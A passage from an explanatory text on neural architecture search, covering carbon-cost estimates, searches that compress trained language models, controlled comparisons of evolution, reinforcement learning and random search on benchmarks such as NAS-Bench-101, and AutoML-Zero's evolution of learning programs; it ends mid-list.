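Misunderstanding how a search scores its candidates also led to a well-known overestimate of its carbon emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that an evolutionary search for a better transformer for translation emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel.

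In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues recalculated Strubell and colleagues' estimate and got 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. Several of them worked at Google, where the search had run. Most of the difference arose because the earlier estimate assumed full-size candidates, while the search had scored small ones, which alone made the estimate nearly 19 times too high. The rest came from Google's processors and data centre, which were more efficient than the average ones Strubell and colleagues had assumed.

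The correction comes from the company that ran the search, but it had access to the actual hardware and settings, and the outside team did not. The original estimate better describes a search run on ordinary equipment without a proxy task. As with the GPU-day totals, the resources a search uses depend more on how the team scores each candidate than on the number of candidates.

### Searching over language models by reusing a trained one

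The old approach of training every candidate is impossible with large language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody could do this for thousands of candidates. Several recent searches therefore start with a trained model and look for a version of it that needs less compute.

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a search at Nvidia. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. Each has an attention part, which lets a token draw information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Puzzle allows 6 versions of the attention part and 9 of the feed-forward part. These include smaller versions and leaving the part out. This gives 54 versions of each layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

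The search never trains any of those models in full. It works on the parts instead:

1. It trains each alternative part to reproduce the output of the original layer, given the original model's input to that layer. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Because the program trains the attention and feed-forward versions separately, it needs 15 per layer instead of 54, or 1,200 in total. This takes about a billion tokens.
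2. It measures the speed and memory use of every version on the target hardware.
3. It puts one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged original model and measures how much the predictions change.
4. It chooses one version for every layer so that the total score is as good as possible within the limits on memory and speed.
5. It trains the assembled model to imitate the original, using up to 45 billion tokens.

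The fourth step is a standard optimisation problem:

$$\max_x \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{score}(i,j)\,x_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{i,j} = 1 \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

where x_{i,j} is 1 if layer i uses version j and 0 otherwise, with further constraints for memory, throughput and delay. Existing software finds good solutions within seconds.

The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, processes 2.17 times as many tokens per second as the original and retains 98.4% of the original's accuracy across a set of benchmarks. It also fits on a single H100 processor. The final training used 0.3% as many tokens as the original model's training, but the method requires an already trained model to start from.

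Adding up scores in this way assumes that the changes do not affect one another. Suppose that two layers do the same job, so the model works well with only one of them. Removing either layer would look harmless, but removing both would lose the function. In the first step, each part also learns from the original model's outputs, not from the altered outputs it will receive later. The final training repairs much of the damage. The assembled model averaged 82.6 on two benchmarks before this training and 85.1 after it, against 85.5 for the original. Scoring candidates this way also limits discovery, because it rewards similarity to the original model. A design that would have been better in some new way gets no credit for it.

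Jet-Nemotron, which Gu, Hu and colleagues at Nvidia described in 2025, also starts from a trained model. It freezes the feed-forward weights and searches only over attention. The search determines which layers need full attention, which takes rapidly more computation as the text gets longer, and which can use a kind that takes less. The team reports accuracy comparable to or better than that of leading small models, with text generation up to 53.6 times faster. Typical gains are smaller, and the design helps most with very long texts.

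Nvidia's more recent work combines the search with the compression. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the company reduced a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. A small set of extra parameters, the architecture router, determines which parts to keep. One loss measures how far the smaller model departs from the original, and trains both the router and the model's weights. Another penalises only the router for exceeding a size limit, which the team derives from the available memory and intended use. No candidate gets a separate score, because the choice of architecture changes gradually along with the weights, much as in DARTS.

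### Training small language models and measuring them on real devices

Liquid AI's searches do train their candidates. In *STAR*, each candidate is a language model with about 125 million weights, trained from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens. A population of 16 evolves for 18 generations, so a search needs about 300 training runs, compared with 20,000 for AmoebaNet-A. The program selects parents by tournament, as in regularised evolution, but it also combines pairs of parents and carries the two best candidates over to each new generation.

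Thomas and colleagues ran one search for designs with both low perplexity and a small cache, the memory in which a language model stores information about earlier tokens. They then enlarged one of the resulting designs to 1.1 billion weights and trained it on 40 billion tokens. Its cache took 86 megabytes, compared with 136 for a hand-designed hybrid of attention and cheaper operations and 805 for a standard transformer. The new design and the hybrid both averaged 59.0 on benchmarks, while the transformer averaged 57.4. The memory saving remained after the design was made nearly ten times larger, which is good evidence for this proxy.

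Liquid AI nevertheless abandoned both measures in its next search. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), perplexity and cache size "do not transfer reliably" to performance on real tasks or to speed and memory use on real devices. The new search trained each candidate on a reference dataset and tested it on more than 50 evaluations. It also ran every candidate on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, and discarded those that were too slow or used too much memory. Liquid AI judges that this change in scoring mattered much more than the choice of search space or search algorithm.

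The search repeatedly chose a simple design, in which most layers use short convolutions and a minority use attention. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, 6 of 16 layers have attention. Adding more elaborate operations did not improve quality within the same limits. The report claims speeds up to twice those of similar models, but the advantage depends on the comparison. These are the speeds on a newer Samsung phone with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens:

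| Model | Prompt tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 229 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 377 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 140 | 39.7 |

LFM2 processes prompts more than twice as fast as Qwen3, but Qwen3 is a larger model. Google's Gemma processes prompts faster than LFM2, and with prompts of 4,000 tokens it also generates text faster. These results do not show a general twofold speed gain over models of the same size. Speed is also only half of the goal, since a fast model may be less accurate.

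*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports a more modest improvement in quality from a search over small hybrid models. The design it found was at least 1.21 percentage points more accurate on commonsense reasoning than every comparison model with 500 million weights, and its perplexity was at least 0.74 lower. *LLMForge* (2026) extended hardware-aware search to several kinds of device, and *DASH* (2026) cut the time to choose a hybrid attention layout to minutes on a single GPU. That time doesn't include training the language model, so it isn't comparable with the 22,400 GPU-days of Zoph and Le, whose search had to train every network it scored.

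## How much the search method contributes

To measure how much the search method contributes to a network's accuracy, researchers have to keep the search space, training recipe and network size the same and change only how the program picks its next candidate. The usual baseline is random search.

### Three methods in the same space

Real and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of regularised evolution, reinforcement learning and random search for image classifiers. All three methods searched the NASNet space on CIFAR-10, using the same code to build, train and score networks. Each method had five runs of 20,000 networks. Each run took about 3,150 GPU-days, so the fifteen runs took about 47,000 GPU-days in total.

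The reinforcement-learning runs used Zoph and colleagues' own algorithm and code, in the search space they had designed for it. Real and colleagues started the controller from settings that Zoph's team had already tuned, then tried eight learning rates. For evolution, they tried five combinations of population size and sample size. Random search has nothing to tune. They decided in advance to exclude the tuning runs from the comparison, so that neither method could benefit from a lucky one. Quoc Le worked on both projects, which reduces the concern that the team took more care with its own algorithm than with its rivals.

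Evolution was ahead early on, reaching half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time the controller took. Real and colleagues decline to give a firmer number for the lead because it depends on the accuracy level chosen for the comparison. By 20,000 networks the two methods had similar accuracy, and both were above random search. The team then enlarged the best networks from every run and trained them for longer. The evolved networks were about as accurate as the controller's and needed fewer operations per image. They were more accurate than the networks from random search, with a similar number of operations.

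In smaller experiments on ordinary processors, the team compared evolution with reinforcement learning on the same five pairings of search space and dataset used to test aging. Evolution led in all five after 5,000 networks, and was equal or better in each at the end. Its advantage was clearest in the largest space, which had nineteen operations and fifteen combinations per cell. Raising the controller's learning rate did not help reinforcement learning catch up in the early stage.

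Real and colleagues warn that their findings may hold only for these search spaces and datasets. They also acknowledge that careful tuning might have produced a better controller, and that random search might match both methods given a very long time. Five runs per method are enough to show a large early lead, but not to rule out a small difference in final accuracy.

Zoph and colleagues had already compared their controller with random search in the NASNet space. After the same number of candidates, the controller's best network was over 1 percentage point more accurate on the validation images, and its best 5 and best 25 networks were also more accurate on average. Yet they call random search only slightly worse, and note that the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's original search over whole networks. They take this as a sign that the NASNet space is well built. The gap was measured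 on networks trained for just 20 epochs, and they do not report how much of it would have remained after full training.

### A table that replaces training

Nobody can repeat searches of this size hundreds of times to see how reliable they are. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *NAS-Bench-101* by training every network in a small search space beforehand and publishing the results as a table.

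A cell in this space has at most seven nodes, including its input and output, and at most nine connections. Each inner node is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or 3×3 max pooling. The full network stacks nine copies of the cell. A description consists of 21 yes-or-no choices, one for each possible connection, and five choices of operation, which makes

$$2^{21} \times 3^5 \approx 510 \text{ million}$$

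descriptions. About 423,000 distinct cells remain after removing invalid descriptions and duplicates. Ying and colleagues trained each cell on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length. This came to more than 5 million trained networks and over 100 years of computation on one of Google's TPU chips.

A search can now look up a score in milliseconds instead of training the network. Each lookup returns one of the three runs at random, so the scores still include training noise. A simulated clock advances by the time that run originally took. When the time is up, the search returns the network with its best validation score. The researchers then subtract that network's average test accuracy from the highest in the table and call the difference regret.

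Each algorithm ran 500 times, for up to 10 million simulated seconds (115 days) per run. Doing this with real training would have taken over 900 TPU-years.

| Method | How it proposes candidates | Result over 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised evolution | Mutates good networks | Among the best three |
| SMAC | Bayesian optimisation with a random forest as its model | Among the best three |
| BOHB | Bayesian optimisation with early stopping | Level with the two above by the end, after a misleading start |
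| REINFORCE | Learns a probability for each choice | Overtook random search about as early, then improved more slowly |
| TPE | Bayesian optimisation that models each choice separately | Fell back to the level of random search |
| Hyperband | Random draws with early stopping | Lacked the speed-up it often shows elsewhere |

The three best methods reached random search's final result about five times faster and then kept improving. They were also the most consistent from run to run, although every method's final regret varied roughly tenfold between its best and worst runs. With that much variation, a comparison based on one run of each method could easily have ranked them incorrectly.

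In another test, with 100 runs per algorithm, regularised evolution also beat a version that removes the worst network instead of the oldest, and both beat random search. The order was the same in a reduced space of 64,500 cells with at most six nodes. These runs are far stronger evidence for removing the oldest network than the three full-scale runs by Real and colleagues, although they come from a much smaller space.

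Reinforcement learning did not get an equally good test. Ying and colleagues first tried an LSTM controller trained with PPO, as in the NASNet search, but it quickly settled on poor designs. They had not tuned it, and they suspect it struggled because so many combinations of choices exceed the limit of nine connections. They replaced it with a much simpler version, which keeps a separate probability for each choice and so cannot represent which choices work well together. Its result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned controller would have ranked.

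The ranking also depends on how the program represents an architecture. Ying and colleagues tried a second representation, in which every connection gets a number between 0 and 1 and the cell keeps only the connections with the highest numbers, so it can never have too many. With this representation, TPE overtook SMAC and BOHB, perhaps partly because SMAC and BOHB kept the settings tuned for the first one. The test did not include regularised evolution, which would have needed major changes to use the new representation.

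Each of the top three methods had at least one of its developers on the benchmark team: Real for regularised evolution, Klein and Hutter for BOHB, and Hutter for SMAC. The table and code are public, though, so other researchers can check the ranking.

Most cells in this search space score above 90%, and the best averages 94.32% on the test images. A cell modelled on ResNet scores 93.12%, so even a perfect search would improve on this well-known human design by only 1.2 points. The networks are also small and were all trained with the same plain recipe, and their accuracy was already well below the CIFAR-10 record in 2019.

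### Why small mutations help

Mutation is useful only if a network's score helps predict the scores of networks one change away. Ying and colleagues could measure this directly, because their table contains the neighbours of every cell. They defined the distance between two cells as the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, where a change adds or removes a connection or swaps an operation. They took long random walks through the space and calculated how strongly the accuracies of cells along each walk were correlated.

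Nearby cells had similar accuracies, but the correlation fell with distance and was indistinguishable from noise beyond about six changes. Individual swaps have moderate effects. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution lowers validation accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with max pooling lowers it by 1.99. Some of the best cells nevertheless contain max pooling, so a search can't treat the average effects as rules.

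The team also looked at how easy it is to get near the top. Eleven other cells are so close to the best one in accuracy that the difference could be noise. Together they account for 11,570 of the 510 million descriptions, so a random description has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of them. But 35.4% of all descriptions are within six changes of one of these.

An idealised calculation shows why that matters. A description has 31 neighbours, 21 from switching a connection on or off and 10 from replacing one of five operations with either of the other two. Suppose a search starts six changes away from a particular top cell. There are 621,026 descriptions at exactly that distance, so making six random changes at once would hit the target about once in 621,026 attempts. Now suppose that the search makes one change at a time, and that the score always shows whether the change was a step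 towards the target, so that the search keeps the good changes and drops the rest. At first, 6 of the 31 possible changes are helpful, then 5, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

$$31\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 76$$

Real searches do worse than this because scores are noisy, some routes to a good cell pass through worse ones, and some neighbours are invalid. The example only shows what a search gains when similar designs have similar scores. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to exploit the same regularity, which is probably why SMAC can keep up with evolution even though it doesn't mutate designs the way evolution does.

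The NASNet space is much too large for such a table, but its mutations are just as small, so the same regularity probably helps evolution there.

### Giving random search a fair chance

Random search is a stronger opponent than its name suggests. If a fraction q of the designs in a space count as good enough, the chance that N random draws include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With 20,000 random draws, the chance of including a design from the best 0.015% is about 95%, whatever the size of the search space. A cleverer method can add something only if designs beyond that level are noticeably better, or if it reaches that level with fewer training runs.

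Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that earlier papers had used random-search baselines that were too weak. On CIFAR-10, Pham and colleagues had trained a single random architecture and the DARTS team had trained 24. Li and Talwalkar acknowledged that Real and colleagues had compared evolution with random search thoroughly, but objected that random search had to train every candidate for the full length, when stopping the poor ones early is much faster. Evolution could use early stopping as well, so the objection concerns the strength of the baseline and does not undermine the finding that selection helped when both methods scored candidates in the same way.

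Their own baseline combines random draws with ASHA, which trains every architecture for one epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to a limit of 300 epochs. If 256 architectures start, 64 continue to 4 epochs, 16 to 16 epochs, 4 to 64 epochs and one to 256 epochs. If each continues from where it stopped, this takes 1,024 epochs in total, whereas training all 256 for 256 epochs would take 65,536. As in any search with short training, an architecture that improves slowly at first may be dropped too early.

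ASHA tried over 700 architectures in the DARTS space in 9 GPU-days. Li and Talwalkar built a second baseline, random search with weight sharing, which works like ENAS without a controller and scores thousands of random architectures. All the errors below are for CIFAR-10 with cutout, so the ENAS figure is lower than the 3.54% it scored without cutout.

| Method | Average error | Best error | Weights | GPU-days |
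|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random architectures (DARTS team) | 3.29% | not given | 3.2 million | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 2.2 million | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 2.71% | 4.3 million | 9.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 3.3 million | 10 |
| ENAS, as published | not given | 2.89% | 4.6 million | 0.5 for one search |

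The result that attracted the most attention is that random search with early stopping reached 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. This comparison favours random search more than it appears to, because 2.85% is the best of ten training runs of the same architecture, and their average was 3.03%. The fairest reading is that this simple baseline came close to ENAS with a network that has less than half as many weights, but after a considerably longer search.

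DARTS was still better than either baseline, but its lead over random search with weight sharing was only 0.07 points, less than the spread between training runs. Both methods share weights, so DARTS's gradient-based way of choosing architectures added little in this comparison. The gap may be somewhat larger, because when Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search, six searches averaged 2.92%, with a range of 2.85% to 3.00%. They had also tried five settings for the method and describe scoring the sampled CIFAR-10 architectures on the test set, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

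On the Penn Treebank text collection, the same baseline found a cell with a test perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 published for DARTS. A second search with different seeds reached only 56.5, so these results do not show that random search is the better method there. A hand-designed network had a perplexity of 54.4, lower than any of the searched cells listed in the paper.

Li and Talwalkar then asked whether anyone could repeat the published searches exactly. They checked 12 papers that introduced search methods at leading conferences since 2018. Six came with code for both the search and the final training, one with code for the final training only, and five with neither. None provided the random seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. This is a strict standard, since a method can work reliably even if nobody can recreate a particular run. DARTS did not meet it, but Li and Talwalkar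 got an error of 2.78%, close to the published 2.76%. They could not match the published ENAS perplexity of 56.3 on text, even when they trained the published architecture with the published code.

One way to measure how much a search method adds is to ask how much more computation random search would need to do equally well. In NAS-Bench-101, random search needed about five times as much computation as the best methods to reach its final accuracy. The factor would be larger at the higher accuracies that random search never reached.

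### Searched networks against average ones

Yang and colleagues used an even weaker baseline. They compared search methods with the average random architecture rather than the best of many. A method that cannot beat this average has not learned anything useful about its search space.

They took eight published methods. For each one, they ran the search eight times, drew eight architectures at random from the same space, and trained all sixteen with that method's own recipe. They did this on five image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and three smaller ones of sports events, indoor scenes and flowers. Their measure is the relative improvement

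$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r that of the random ones. The spaces and recipes differ from method to method, but each method competes only with random networks that had the same advantages. The last column adds the average across the five collections.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Scenes | Flowers | Average |
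|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 | −0.66 |
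| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 | −0.87 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched networks were worse than the random ones. The average improvement over all 40 was 0.14%, and only PDARTS had a gain on every collection. The methods were most consistent on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight beat the random networks' average. Yang and colleagues point out that most of the methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10. For the other collections, they kept the same settings and only made the networks smaller. Retuning might have improved those results, but it would also have added to the search's computing time, and papers in the field did not report how long tuning took.

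*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Sciuto, Yu and colleagues, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion about DARTS, ENAS and NAO. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that experts had engineered those three search spaces so well that any random architecture performs very well, and it recommended random search with early stopping, averaged over several seeds, as a baseline.

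In the DARTS space, a search has little room to improve on random sampling. DARTS has a published error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, which is only 0.21 points above the 97.03% average of the 214 random architectures that Yang and colleagues trained. If accuracies in the space follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation they measured, 0.23 points, the best of three or four random architectures would be expected to do about as well as DARTS. This calculation is rough because two different teams trained the networks, but both used the same main training techniques.

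Yang and colleagues next replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, containing plain convolutions as large as 11×11 in place of the efficient separable ones. They trained 56 random architectures with these operations, and the accuracies were only 0.18 points lower. They conclude that the hand-designed layout around the operations matters more than the operations, which are a large part of what the search chooses. However, large plain convolutions need many more weights, so the efficient operations may still be worth using on a phone even if they barely affect accuracy.

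If the layout matters so much, people can also improve the search space directly. Radosavovic and colleagues did this in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They sampled many networks from a broad space, looked at the distribution of errors, and narrowed the space with simple rules based on what the better networks had in common. Their aim was to improve the average network in the space. This makes the final search easier, but it leaves the important decisions with the researchers.

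### What the training recipe adds

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of different methods differed more from each other than any method did from its own baseline. Those baselines used different search spaces and training procedures, so the team tested the effect of training separately. They trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with ten training recipes.

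The simplest recipe trains for 600 epochs with no special techniques. The most elaborate one adds:

- auxiliary towers, which are extra classifiers attached partway through the network during training;
- DropPath, which randomly switches off paths;
- cutout;
- AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen changes to the training images;
- 1,500 epochs instead of 600;
- more channels in every layer.

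The elaborate recipe raised accuracy by over 3 points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15% with the elaborate recipe, 0.25 points below the record at the time. The recipes had similar effects on ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, so the benefit is not limited to searched cells.

One item on the list, extra channels, is not really a training technique because it makes the network bigger, so some of the 3 points come from size. The comparison also sets many improvements, which many researchers had developed over several years, against a single choice of architecture. Even so, the result means that when a paper combines a new method with a new training recipe and reports a gain of half a point, the recipe is the more likely explanation. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because every network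 in the test already had a good one. Yang and colleagues recommend that papers report accuracy both with and without these training techniques.

This also affects how to read AmoebaNet's records, which depended partly on cutout and very wide networks. Real and colleagues' claim that evolution works better than random search comes instead from a comparison in which every method's networks had the same training.

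### When the choice of method matters

Real et al. and Ying et al. found that the search method makes a measurable difference. Li and Talwalkar found only a small difference, and Yang et al. often found none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested.

Regularised evolution was not among the eight methods Yang and colleagues tested. All but NSGANET and NAO share weights between candidates, and rankings from shared weights are often unreliable. A search based on poor scores will choose poorly even if its selection rule is good, so the small gains may reflect the scoring as much as the search. NSGANET, an evolutionary method that trains its candidates separately, has the highest average in the table, although it did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10. NAO doesn't share weights either, and its average is among the lowest. Two methods are too few to show whether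 the others would have done better with more reliable scores.

The search spaces matter at least as much. In a space where nearly every network scores within half a point of the average, even an ideal method can gain very little, and training noise can hide that gain. Tests in such a space cannot distinguish a good method from a useless one. Yang and colleagues accept this point and call for spaces that can produce both good and bad networks.

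The choice of search method matters more in larger search spaces. Evolution's lead over reinforcement learning was clearest in the largest space that Real and colleagues tried, and the difference between aging and non-aging evolution was also clearest in their larger spaces. Methods differ even more in sparse spaces such as that of AutoML-Zero, where candidates are whole learning programs and random ones almost never work. In a dense space, where good candidates are common, most of the result comes from the people who designed the space.

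A good search method can also save time without finding a better network. If each candidate takes hours to train, a method that needs a fifth as many candidates as random search is useful even when random search would eventually find an equally good network. The studies that measure only final accuracy don't capture this benefit.

Later tables have made such comparisons possible for more methods but not for larger spaces. NAS-Bench-101 cannot directly test methods that share weights, because it records the results of networks trained one at a time. NAS-Bench-1Shot1 works around this, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021), by arranging the same data into three spaces of increasing complexity. A search can then train one large shared network and look up the recorded results of the architectures it chooses. Dong and Yang's *NAS-Bench-201* (2020)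 covers a new space that suits almost any method, gives results on three image datasets, and compares ten algorithms. *NATS-Bench* (2020) adds a separate space in which the candidates differ in size instead of layout.

The spaces must be small because every network in them is trained in advance. NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 cells, so a search with Real and colleagues' budget of 20,000 networks could try them all. In NAS-Bench-101, the same budget would cover about 5% of the cells. These tables are good for measuring how quickly a method finds a strong network, but they cannot show whether it would succeed in a space where it can test only one design in many trillions.

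Researchers still use NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimisation over discrete choices, includes both among its test problems. The networks in these benchmarks are small convolutional classifiers trained on images no larger than those in CIFAR-10, so a ranking of search methods on them may not carry over to language models. Searches for language-model architectures train far fewer candidates, often only a few hundred, which makes an early lead like evolution's more valuable but also makes repeated controlled runs harder to carry out.

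## Searching over whole learning algorithms

Almost any random design in the NASNet space can learn to classify images, because people built the space from parts that already worked. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed those parts. Their candidates are complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, so the search must find the model, its starting weights and the rule that trains it. They argue that expert-made parts steer a search towards designs people already know, and that assembling a good set of parts uses up the research time that automation is meant to save.

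### Programs made of school mathematics

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict computes an output for one example. Learn then uses the correct answer to update the stored values. The functions share a small memory, which holds a few scalars (single numbers), vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). Every entry is zero before Setup runs.

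To score a program, the search runs Setup and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. On the validation examples it runs only Predict, so the program has no access to their labels. When a search uses several tasks, the program's fitness is its median score across them.

Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to values in memory. The team chose operations that a school might teach before calculus, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, and some probability. The list contains no derivatives, so a program can learn by gradient descent only if its lines happen to compute the gradient.

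The search method is regularised evolution, usually with a sample size of ten, and in the main experiments every program starts out empty. A mutation does one of three things:

- it inserts a random line or deletes an existing one, with deletion twice as likely so that programs don't keep growing;
- it replaces all the lines in one of the three functions with random ones;
- it changes one argument of one line, such as a memory address or a constant.

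One child in ten is an exact copy of its parent.

### Linear regression in six lines

In a linear regression task, each label is a weighted sum of the example's features, and the program has to find the weights. This illustrative program does so with operations from AutoML-Zero's list:

```
def Setup():
    s2 = 0.1            # learning rate
def Predict():          # v0 = features
    s1 = dot(v1, v0)    # prediction
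def Learn():            # s0 = label
    s3 = s0 - s1        # error
    s3 = s2 * s3        # error times learning rate
    v2 = s3 * v0        # change in the weights
    v1 = v1 + v2        # new weights
```

The vector v1 holds the weights, w. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2 = -(y - w \cdot x)\,x$$

where x is the features and y the label. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of this gradient, which means adding the error times the features times the learning rate. The four lines of Learn do exactly that.

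Suppose the true weights are (1, 2) and the first example has features (1, 2), so its label is 5. The learned weights start at (0, 0), so the prediction is 0 and the error is 5. Learn multiplies the error by 0.1, which gives 0.5, and adds 0.5 times the features to the weights, which become (0.5, 1). The next example has features (2, 0) and label 2. The prediction is now 1 and the error is 1, so the weights become (0.7, 1). With more examples, they approach (1, 2).

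The program is short, but a small mistake can break it. Without the line in Setup, for example, the learning rate is 0 and the weights never change.

### Why random search fails

Real and colleagues measured how rare such programs are by generating random ones and counting those that did better than a hand-written linear regressor. They made the task as easy as they could by allowing only the operations that the known solution needs and fixing the length of each function. Even so, only about 1 program in 10⁷ beat the regressor. They report that for some trivial tasks the figure can be as low as 1 in 10¹².

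The odds worsen quickly as more lines have to be right. As a rough calculation, if each line had a 1 in 15 chance of being right, a random program would get six lines right about once in 11 million attempts and ten lines right about once in 580 billion.

On linear regression, evolution found good programs five times as often as random search for the same number of evaluations. The true ratio may be higher, because the team counted at most one success per evolution run to avoid counting copies of the same program. The other tasks of this kind differed in whether the labels included a constant and whether the search had to find the whole algorithm or only Learn. Evolution's lead grew as good programs became rarer, and random search found no good programs for data that no linear model can fit.

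Evolution gains by keeping partial successes, as it does in architecture search. That probably explains why its lead was modest on linear regression, where a program with half the right lines often performs no better than one with none.

### Making evolution fast enough

Evolution still needs an enormous number of attempts. The team's software tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, mainly because the tasks were tiny. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which the team reduced to between 8 and 256 by multiplying the image by a random matrix. The programs only had to tell two classes apart. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, the team used 36 for the search and 9 for choosing among the winners.

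Detecting equivalent programs made the search four times faster. Many mutations, such as adding a line that writes to an address no other line reads, have no effect. Before a full evaluation, the search therefore runs each program on ten training and ten validation examples and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of 100,000 in storage, the program gets the stored score. It still joins the population, because later mutations may affect it differently. One drawback is that the search no longer re-evaluates exact copies, which serve as retests in architecture search.

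Rejecting weak programs early sped up the search by a further factor of five. The search stops training a program that fails to reach a minimum accuracy, called a hurdle, which it keeps at the 75th percentile of the current population.

The team also ran many populations in parallel, one per worker. Each worker regularly exchanged half of its population for random programs from all the workers, a process called migration. Half the workers trained on handwritten digits instead of CIFAR-10, to make the programs more diverse.

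The team introduced these additions one at a time to find out which helped, with 30 runs of 1,000 workers at each stage. The table shows accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 pairs and the share of runs that beat a simple neural network, which scored 75.0%.

| Search method | Average best accuracy | Runs that beat the network |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised evolution | 70.3% | 0% |
| With migration | 70.7% | 0% |
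| With equivalence checking as well | 72.4% | 13% |
| With digits for half the workers as well | 72.9% | 27% |
| With early rejection as well | 73.8% | 53% |

With 30 runs per row, the shares are uncertain by up to 18 percentage points, so some neighbouring rows may not differ. The overall improvement is clear, though, and average accuracy rose in the same order with 100 workers and with 10. The amount of computation also mattered. The complete method beat the network in 10% of runs with 100 workers and in none with 10.

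### Rediscovering backpropagation

For a harder test, Real and colleagues generated data with a teacher, a small neural network with random weights. Its labels were

$$L(x) = u \cdot \operatorname{ReLU}(Mx)$$

where M is a matrix, u is a vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the search used a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants. With 100 teachers, one set of constants could no longer work, so a good program had to learn the weights each time.

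In that case evolution produced a two-layer network that trains by backpropagation. Predict has three lines that match the teacher's formula. Learn computes the error, passes it back through the second layer, and updates both sets of weights. The update for the second layer is approximate because it accounts for whether each unit was active, but not how strongly.

The team gave the search a good deal of help. They allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network of this kind and fixed the three functions at 21, 3 and 9 lines. Using teachers also guaranteed that a neural network was the right answer. Evolution still had to find the gradient formula, since none of the operations computes it.

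### Results on images

The team then removed most of this help. Predict and Learn could use 58 operations each, the functions could vary in length, and all programs started empty. Each run used 10,000 processor cores, and in 13 of 20 runs the resulting program beat a two-layer network on unseen pairs of classes.

The team tuned the best program's constants, then tested it on full-size images. They tuned two hand-designed baselines with as much computation as they had used to evolve and tune the program. The table gives the accuracy at telling two classes apart.

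| Dataset | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The program beat both baselines on all four datasets, although it had evolved only on CIFAR-10 and images of digits. Its 1.84-point lead on CIFAR-10 was much larger than the variation between training runs. However, the baselines were simple, and the search space had no practical way to express a convolution, so the program was not competitive with the image networks of the time.

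Four of its features made a measurable difference when the team removed them and tuned the program again:

- It uses the sum of its weights from all training steps to make predictions, instead of the final weights. Removing this lowered accuracy by 4.11 points.
- It weighs products of pairs of input numbers instead of single numbers (1.46 points).
- It scales every gradient to the same length (1.20 points).
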